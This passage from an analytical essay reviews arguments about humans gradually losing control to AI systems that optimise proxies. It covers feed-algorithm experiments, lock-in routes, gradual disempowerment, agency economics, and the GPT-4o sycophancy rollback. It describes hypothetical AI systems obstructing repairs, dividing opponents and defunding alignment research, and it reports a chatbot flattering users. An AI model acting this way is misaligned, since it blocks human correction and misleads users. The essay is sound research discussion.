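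Replies are the likely cause. People mostly like and repost what they agree with, but they also reply to argue, and X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Someone who argues with a post may therefore see more posts like it. Epstein and colleagues did not test this explanation causally, and their data on individual behavior cover only 961 actions by 149 people.

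For *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) interviewed 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with unreliable sources. The participants blamed algorithms that put engagement ahead of quality. When they built a feed for an imaginary user, they rated it more satisfying than one that maximized engagement. The researchers left out people who showed no gap between the news they said they wanted and the news they engaged with, so the study can't be used to estimate how common the gap is.

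Not all users object to algorithmic feeds. According to YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, Americans prefer chronological feeds by 46% to 26%, but the heaviest social media users prefer algorithmic ones by 44% to 38%.

### Experiments that change people's feeds

Audits show what an algorithm selects, but not how the selection affects people. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid 4,965 American users to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and made opinions on policy and current events more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, those who switched were 5.5 percentage points more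 likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable.

Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Neither change affected people's party identification, wellbeing, or affective polarization (how much more warmly they feel toward their own party than the other).

The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those activists after it was switched off, which helps explain why switching it off had so little effect. It may also matter that the algorithmic feed was the default, because the quarter of participants who started on the chronological feed may have responded differently from everyone else.

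The asymmetry may help explain an earlier null result. During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones and detected no effect on the users' political attitudes or polarization. That experiment only switched algorithms off, so it could have missed lasting effects of users' earlier exposure to them.

Other experiments changed the content of a feed more directly. Gauthier and colleagues mention one on X that did affect polarization by moving posts expressing partisan animosity and antidemocratic attitudes up or down. On YouTube, the experiments in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* gave some viewers recommendations that mostly shared the slant of the video they had just watched, and gave others a balanced mix. The effects were limited,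 but each person watched at most five videos in one session.

All of these experiments leave out one possible effect. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people who post learn from the ranking what will spread, which gradually changes what there is to read. Someone who switches to a chronological feed still reads posts by people who have learned what the algorithm promotes. If Clementson is right, comparing two groups of users on the same platform will underestimate the total effect, though the argument does not establish by how much.

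### Do algorithms make people extreme in order to predict them?

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made a stronger claim in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He argued that algorithms built to maximize clicks learn to make their users more predictable, because predictable users are easier to supply with items they will click on. People with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, he wrote, so the algorithms push users toward extremes.

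This requires the algorithm to get credit for clicks that come long after the posts that changed the user. A system trained only to predict reactions to the next post gets no such credit. Reinforcement learning on engagement over months could provide it. So could companies when they test different versions of an algorithm and keep those that bring users back, and they might select one that changes people without knowing why it works. This resembles Christiano's reply to Ngo that humans do the trial and error, even if the system does not.

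The evidence so far gives Russell's claim little support. Seven weeks of using X's algorithm moved people's opinions to the right but did not increase polarization, and the YouTube experiments found little polarization either. The shift in opinion about the Trump investigations seems to have been concentrated among Trump's more loyal supporters, which fits Russell's claim somewhat better. But none of these studies measured whether users became easier to predict, which is the main part of his claim. The angry and partisan tweets in the Twitter audit also have a simpler explanation, which is that people react to such tweets and the algorithm selects what people react to.

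Viewers often reach extremist videos on YouTube through subscriptions and links from other sites, according to later studies that Milli and colleagues recount. These findings weaken the once widespread suspicion that YouTube's recommendations lead viewers to such videos step by step, but they don't rule it out, since an earlier recommendation may have led viewers to subscribe. On X, the algorithm did change whom people chose to follow.

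Christiano does not think that Facebook's feed steers the future in a meaningful sense, and everything the audits found is compatible with his view. An algorithm can fill a feed with posts that people would rather not see, and even shift their opinions, without working toward any particular future. Feeds are therefore fairly good evidence that a proxy can diverge from what people want, but they are a poor model of the later stages of his scenario, in which AI systems pursue their measures over years and make most of the decisions.

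## Whether people would notice and correct the problem

When a proxy fails, people can often repair it. A mayor who finds that the police have been discouraging victims from reporting crimes can survey residents instead of counting reports. Christiano expects such repairs to work only until the systems become too complex for people to predict by reasoning which repairs would help. People would then have to choose repairs by trial and error, and the measure they used to judge them, such as residents' sense of security, would be another proxy.

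This explains why correction would get harder, but not why it would fail permanently. The argument also needs to explain how a bad situation could become permanent.

### Five routes to lock-in

Clarke describes five:

1. Short-term incentives: a police chief who gives up a cheap predictive algorithm may see reported crime rise and lose the job, even if the algorithm was doing harm.
2. Regulatory capture: people who profit from the systems lobby against limits on them, as Facebook did in 2019 when it spent $17 million on lobbying the US government.
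3. Ambiguity: people really are better off for a time, and defenders of the systems can cite good figures while critics have only a vague sense that something is wrong.
4. Dependency: once AI does most of the work of doctors and lawyers, medical and law schools close, and nobody has the skills to take over again.
5. Opposition: AI systems obstruct repairs that would lower their scores.

Incentives, capture and ambiguity mainly explain why people might be slow to correct the problem. Dependency on AI systems and opposition from them could make the delay permanent, and Rohin Shah considered these the main reasons to expect lock-in. How much opposition to expect depends on how general the systems are. A narrow policing system that minimizes each day's complaints might better protect people who don't complain, but spending years changing public opinion wouldn't serve that goal. A more general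 system might divide its opponents or cut funding for research into better AI.

Even the policing example was ambiguous. Clarke had cited algorithms that are biased against people of color, and Shah asked whether people would, on reflection, prefer the alternative of more crime, higher costs and only human bias. Clarke conceded the point but added that each such choice can entrench the algorithm and set a precedent for others.

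The closest historical precedent Clarke gives is the colonization of New Zealand. In 1769 the Māori were the only people there, and by 1872 the British had a great deal of control over the country's future. Each tribe had good reason to trade land for guns and metal tools, because tribes without guns suffered terribly in the Musket Wars. But together the tribes were giving settlers the land on which they would build their power. In 1848 the British bought over 30% of the country for about 225,000 New Zealand dollars in today's money. The danger was also unclear, because trade made the Māori richer at first. About 540 chiefs signed the Māori version of the Treaty of Waitangi, knowing that it would bring more settlers. Once established, the British broke agreements, confiscated land and went to war.

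This history shows that a people can lose control of its future through a series of individually sensible trades. It is weaker evidence about proxies, because the British had their own aims from the start and so resemble AI systems that seek power more than systems that pursue a badly chosen measure. The case also doesn't illustrate regulatory capture or dependency. Clarke chose precedents in which lasting harm occurred, and left it to later work to look for cases where the same pressures didn't cause lock-in. One candidate is the 1987 Montreal Protocol, under which countries phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, even though companies were profiting from them.

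### Losing control without power-seeking AI

Christiano later wrote that power-seeking AI was the main way the problem would become permanent. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) cites his essay but argues that people could permanently lose control even if no AI system sought power.

Economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people. About 60% of US GDP pays for labor, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, so companies have to sell what people want. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gives them a reason to educate their citizens and keep them reasonably content. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to listen to them less. If AI did most of the work and generated most of the tax revenue, other states could become more like these oil states.

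This version of the argument does not require a faulty measure. Even if every AI system did exactly what its operator asked, people would still lose the leverage that their labor gives them, so solving intent alignment would not be enough. The argument also explains how a remedy in one part of society could cause trouble in another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can still buy things, but they now rely for that income on a state that no longer needs their labor.

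Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking how much influence people still have. Their suggested measures include the share of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI, and the complexity of legislation as a proxy for how well people can understand it. These measures might give early warning. But a government judged on the complexity of its laws could shorten them without making them clearer. Christiano expects the same difficulty with repairs in general.

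Jedlička (2026, *Why do we need social singularity?*) objects that scenarios in which people lose control include only feedback that makes matters worse and assume that people will not act. Workers have resisted new technology before. In 1811 and 1812 English textile workers, the Luddites, broke the machines that threatened their jobs. Farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and in 2023 American screenwriters went on strike partly to limit the use of AI. Jedlička also expects countries with different institutions to adopt AI at different speeds, which makes a uniform, worldwide loss of control less likely.

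People probably would resist, but they might not succeed. Jedlička grants that the direct effects of machine-breaking often didn't last and that current protests are too small to stop the spread of AI. Kulveit and colleagues argue that unions lose leverage when employers can use AI instead, and that automated surveillance could let a state shut down unrest before it has any effect. Jedlička's objection is therefore strongest for the early years, while employers and governments still need the people who would resist.

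### The case for correction

The LessWrong critic who questioned the focus on measurability also gave an example of easy correction. In the late 1940s the American mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, a method for finding the best choice under many constraints. He later used it to plan his own diet, and told his wife to feed him whatever diet the computer produced. The first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig took vinegar off the list of foods, and the next answer included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts he settled for a common-sense diet. The critic argued that people normally try a new method widely, notice where it gives bad answers, and stop using it there.

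Another participant replied that Dantzig's program only gave advice, which he could ignore, while a deployed AI system acts and may do something unexpected before anyone realizes. Its mistakes are also subtler. A diet that looked sensible but damaged the heart over 20 years would be much harder to reject than one with 500 gallons of vinegar. Shah added that Christiano's scenario applies only once AI is responsible for most of the economy, perhaps over 90%, and that this has hardly any precedent. If so, the history of earlier technologies is weak evidence for the scenario as well as against it. The researcher Ben Garfinkel thought the existing history was evidence against it, because people have used more and more proxies and pursued them harder since the Industrial Revolution, and life has kept getting better.

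Shah was also optimistic because people may be able to use AI to improve their reasoning, while Christiano seems to assume that human reasoning stays about as good as it is now. Similarly, Carl Shulman expected people to use fairly well-aligned AI to reverse harms such as click-maximizing feeds. One commenter objected that systems that are only somewhat aligned might pursue the wrong thing when people ask them to align other systems, so people would have to check their solutions. If people can do that, the commenter argued, supervising AI can't have been very hard in the first place. That conclusion is too strong, because checking a solution is often much easier than finding it, but the objection does show that Shulman's hope depends on people being able to recognize a good repair.

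Richard Ngo asked why people couldn't just keep working on alignment and replace the bad systems with better ones. Christiano answered that they might keep working and keep failing. He thought the problem could be extremely hard, and that even a billion dollars a year might go mostly to irrelevant research. He also found it plausible that massive investment would begin only five to ten years before a singularity. People might then try to replace the systems and fail, or they might never try because they could no longer perceive what was happening and everything looked fine to them. This answer relies heavily on very rapid change. If AI progress slowed, people would have much longer to find replacements, and Ngo's question would be harder to answer.

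### Do smarter agents do more harm?

Economists call someone who acts for another person an agent, and the person who hires them a principal. Because the principal can't observe everything the agent knows and does, the agent may earn an agency rent, a gain beyond the pay needed to get the work done. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson argued that Christiano's fears don't fit the large literature on these relationships.

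Suppose a principal's project could be worth 100, but 10 is lost because the agent is hard to monitor. If a more capable agent doubles both numbers, the principal ends up with 180 instead of 90. For people to end up worse off, the losses from delegation would have to grow much faster than the gains. Hanson knew of no research showing that smarter agents have this effect, and economists usually find modest losses in their models, even though those models assume perfectly rational agents. He imagined a rich twelve-year-old who has to hire people to manage a fortune, and doubted that the child would do worse with smarter ones.

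Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that there have been several such children in history. Edward V of England was twelve when his protector deposed him and became Richard III. Armstrong argued that agents in business behave fairly well because institutions punish them if they don't, and that people can't count on institutions to control powerful AI. He also noted that advisers have deposed many adult rulers. But as a commenter replied, the test is whether child rulers lose their thrones more often than adults do. If they don't, that is some evidence that a wider gap in ability doesn't make delegation more dangerous.

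Christiano told Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson, who had searched the economic literature for lessons about AI, that his scenario does not need unusually high agency rents. Ordinary rents could accumulate until AI systems had more influence over the future than people did, even while people grew richer. Suppose all wealth grows by 5% a year, and each year AI systems gain 2% of what people own. After 50 years, people would be about four times as rich as at the start, but their share of all wealth would have fallen from 100% to 36%.

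The example assumes that AI systems can keep what they gain. But people will own these systems, at least at first, and competition could reduce the rents. That competition might be fierce, because AI systems are easy to copy. Wei Dai pointed out that agents who bid against each other for work may earn no rent at all, and Carlier and Davidson weakened their claim that AI agents would get some rents to a claim that they could.

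Carlier and Davidson also doubted that we can learn much about AI from the existing models. After an extensive search, they found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. Most models also assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take, whereas many fears about AI concern actions that nobody foresaw.

Hanson answered that real principals are often unaware of what their agents might do. He argued that if models that ignore this had failed to explain a large part of real agency problems, economists would have had plenty of reason to improve them. He thought critics should either show that AI is very different in this respect or build the missing models themselves. Carlier and Davidson said that economists expected to learn little from such models because the conclusions follow almost directly from the assumptions. Hanson replied that the same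 is true of supply and demand, which is still useful.

Hanson makes a good objection to the claim that delegating to smarter agents would make people poorer, and Christiano's essay gives no economic evidence for that claim. But models that already assume perfect rationality can't show what happens as agents get smarter, and Hanson's argument doesn't settle whether people could become richer while losing control.

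### Facebook's ranking and OpenAI's flattering chatbot

Companies have already had to correct systems that did well on the wrong measure. Facebook's case began as an attempt to fix its News Feed. On 11 January 2018, according to Fortune's *Mark Zuckerberg Promises to Make Your Facebook Feed ‘More Meaningful’* (2018), the company began changing the feed to favor what friends and family share over posts from publishers and brands. Mosseri (2018), writing as head of News Feed, explained in *Bringing People Closer Together* that Facebook already ranked posts by how many people reacted to them, commented on them or shared them, and would now also predict which posts would lead to conversations and "meaningful interactions between people."

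In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported, from leaked documents, that Facebook's own researchers had found that its new ranking, which favored posts that started conversations, rewarded outrage, and that publishers and European political parties had complained about it. In spring 2020 the company stopped giving extra weight to posts about politics and health that users were likely to reshare. Mark Zuckerberg was unwilling to extend this change to other topics if it would noticeably reduce the interactions Facebook measured. The Washington Post later reported that in September 2020 Facebook also cut the weight of the "angry" reaction to zero, and that Facebook's data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and were just as active as before. Facebook denied that its ranking was the source of society's divisions.

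OpenAI corrected its mistake much faster. On 25 April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, after training it partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. VentureBeat (2025) reported that the new version praised almost any idea, however impractical or harmful. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledged that the update also fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, some testers had found the model slightly "off" before its release. But OpenAI had not told them to look for flattery, and users in trials had rated the update well, so the company released it. After users complained, OpenAI began restoring the earlier version on 28 April, and The Decoder (2025) reported that all free users had it back by the next day.

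| | Facebook's ranking (2018) | GPT-4o update (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| What the company measured | Reactions, comments and shares | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and trials with users |
| Who noticed | Its own researchers, publishers and political parties | Some testers, then many users |
| Time until correction | More than two years, and then only in part | Three days until withdrawal began |
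| Cost of correction | Feared loss of interactions, though one fix did not reduce activity | The loss of one update |

Much of the difference probably comes from how visible the harm was. A user can recognize flattery in a single conversation, but showing that an algorithm favors anger takes a comparison of many feeds, like the Twitter audit. OpenAI also had the previous model ready to use. At both companies, some people sensed a problem early, but the companies gave more weight to good results on a measure. OpenAI explained in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback."

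The GPT-4o case is good evidence that people can correct a proxy quickly when its failure is obvious and the old system is still available. In Facebook's case, incentives and ambiguity delayed a repair, as Clarke would expect. But both companies could change their systems whenever they chose, so neither case tests dependency or opposition, the two factors most likely to make a problem permanent.

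### How bad would the result be?

People who accept that humans could lose control disagree about what life would be like afterward. Clarke lists four possibilities. People might slowly go extinct, as insects do in a world that humans run. They might be free of disease but spend their lives in addictive, unrewarding virtual worlds. They might live better than today while controlling only about 1% of the resources that humanity could otherwise have reached in space. Or they might correct the proxies along the way and live very well, though still without using all of those resources. Clarke thinks Christiano had something like the third outcome in mind, but sees no clear reason to consider it the most likely.

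A bad measure can do more damage in some human institutions than in others. CompStat, a system that American police departments use to track crime, influenced officers' pay and promotion. One year, reported crime in New York fell 80%, but officers said in interviews that the real fall was about 40%. Clarke suspects that the pressure to produce good figures made cities less safe than they would otherwise have been, although the officers' estimate is still a large fall. The pressure on academics to publish also distorts their work, but much important research continues and there may be no clearly better system. AI systems that pursue simple measures might lack the common sense and the checks and balances that limit the harm in human institutions.

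Shah usually pictures a world in which everyone alive leads a great life but has little say over the future. Daily life would be better than it is now, but he would still count this as a loss of more than 99% of the future's potential value. When he described this picture to about six people interested in AI safety, none shared it, and they expected daily life to be worse than it is now. Donald Hobson, another commenter, thought that almost any easy-to-measure goal, pursued hard enough, would leave no room for humans.

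Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible outcomes. In what they call relative disempowerment, people keep their wealth but lose influence. They compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways are more vibrant than ever but are marginal within modern states. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many people can't afford necessities. The first could lead to the second. Carlier and Davidson were not sure why people should care about their share of influence if their total influence was growing. But they suggested that because resources are finite, AI systems' gains would eventually leave less for people.
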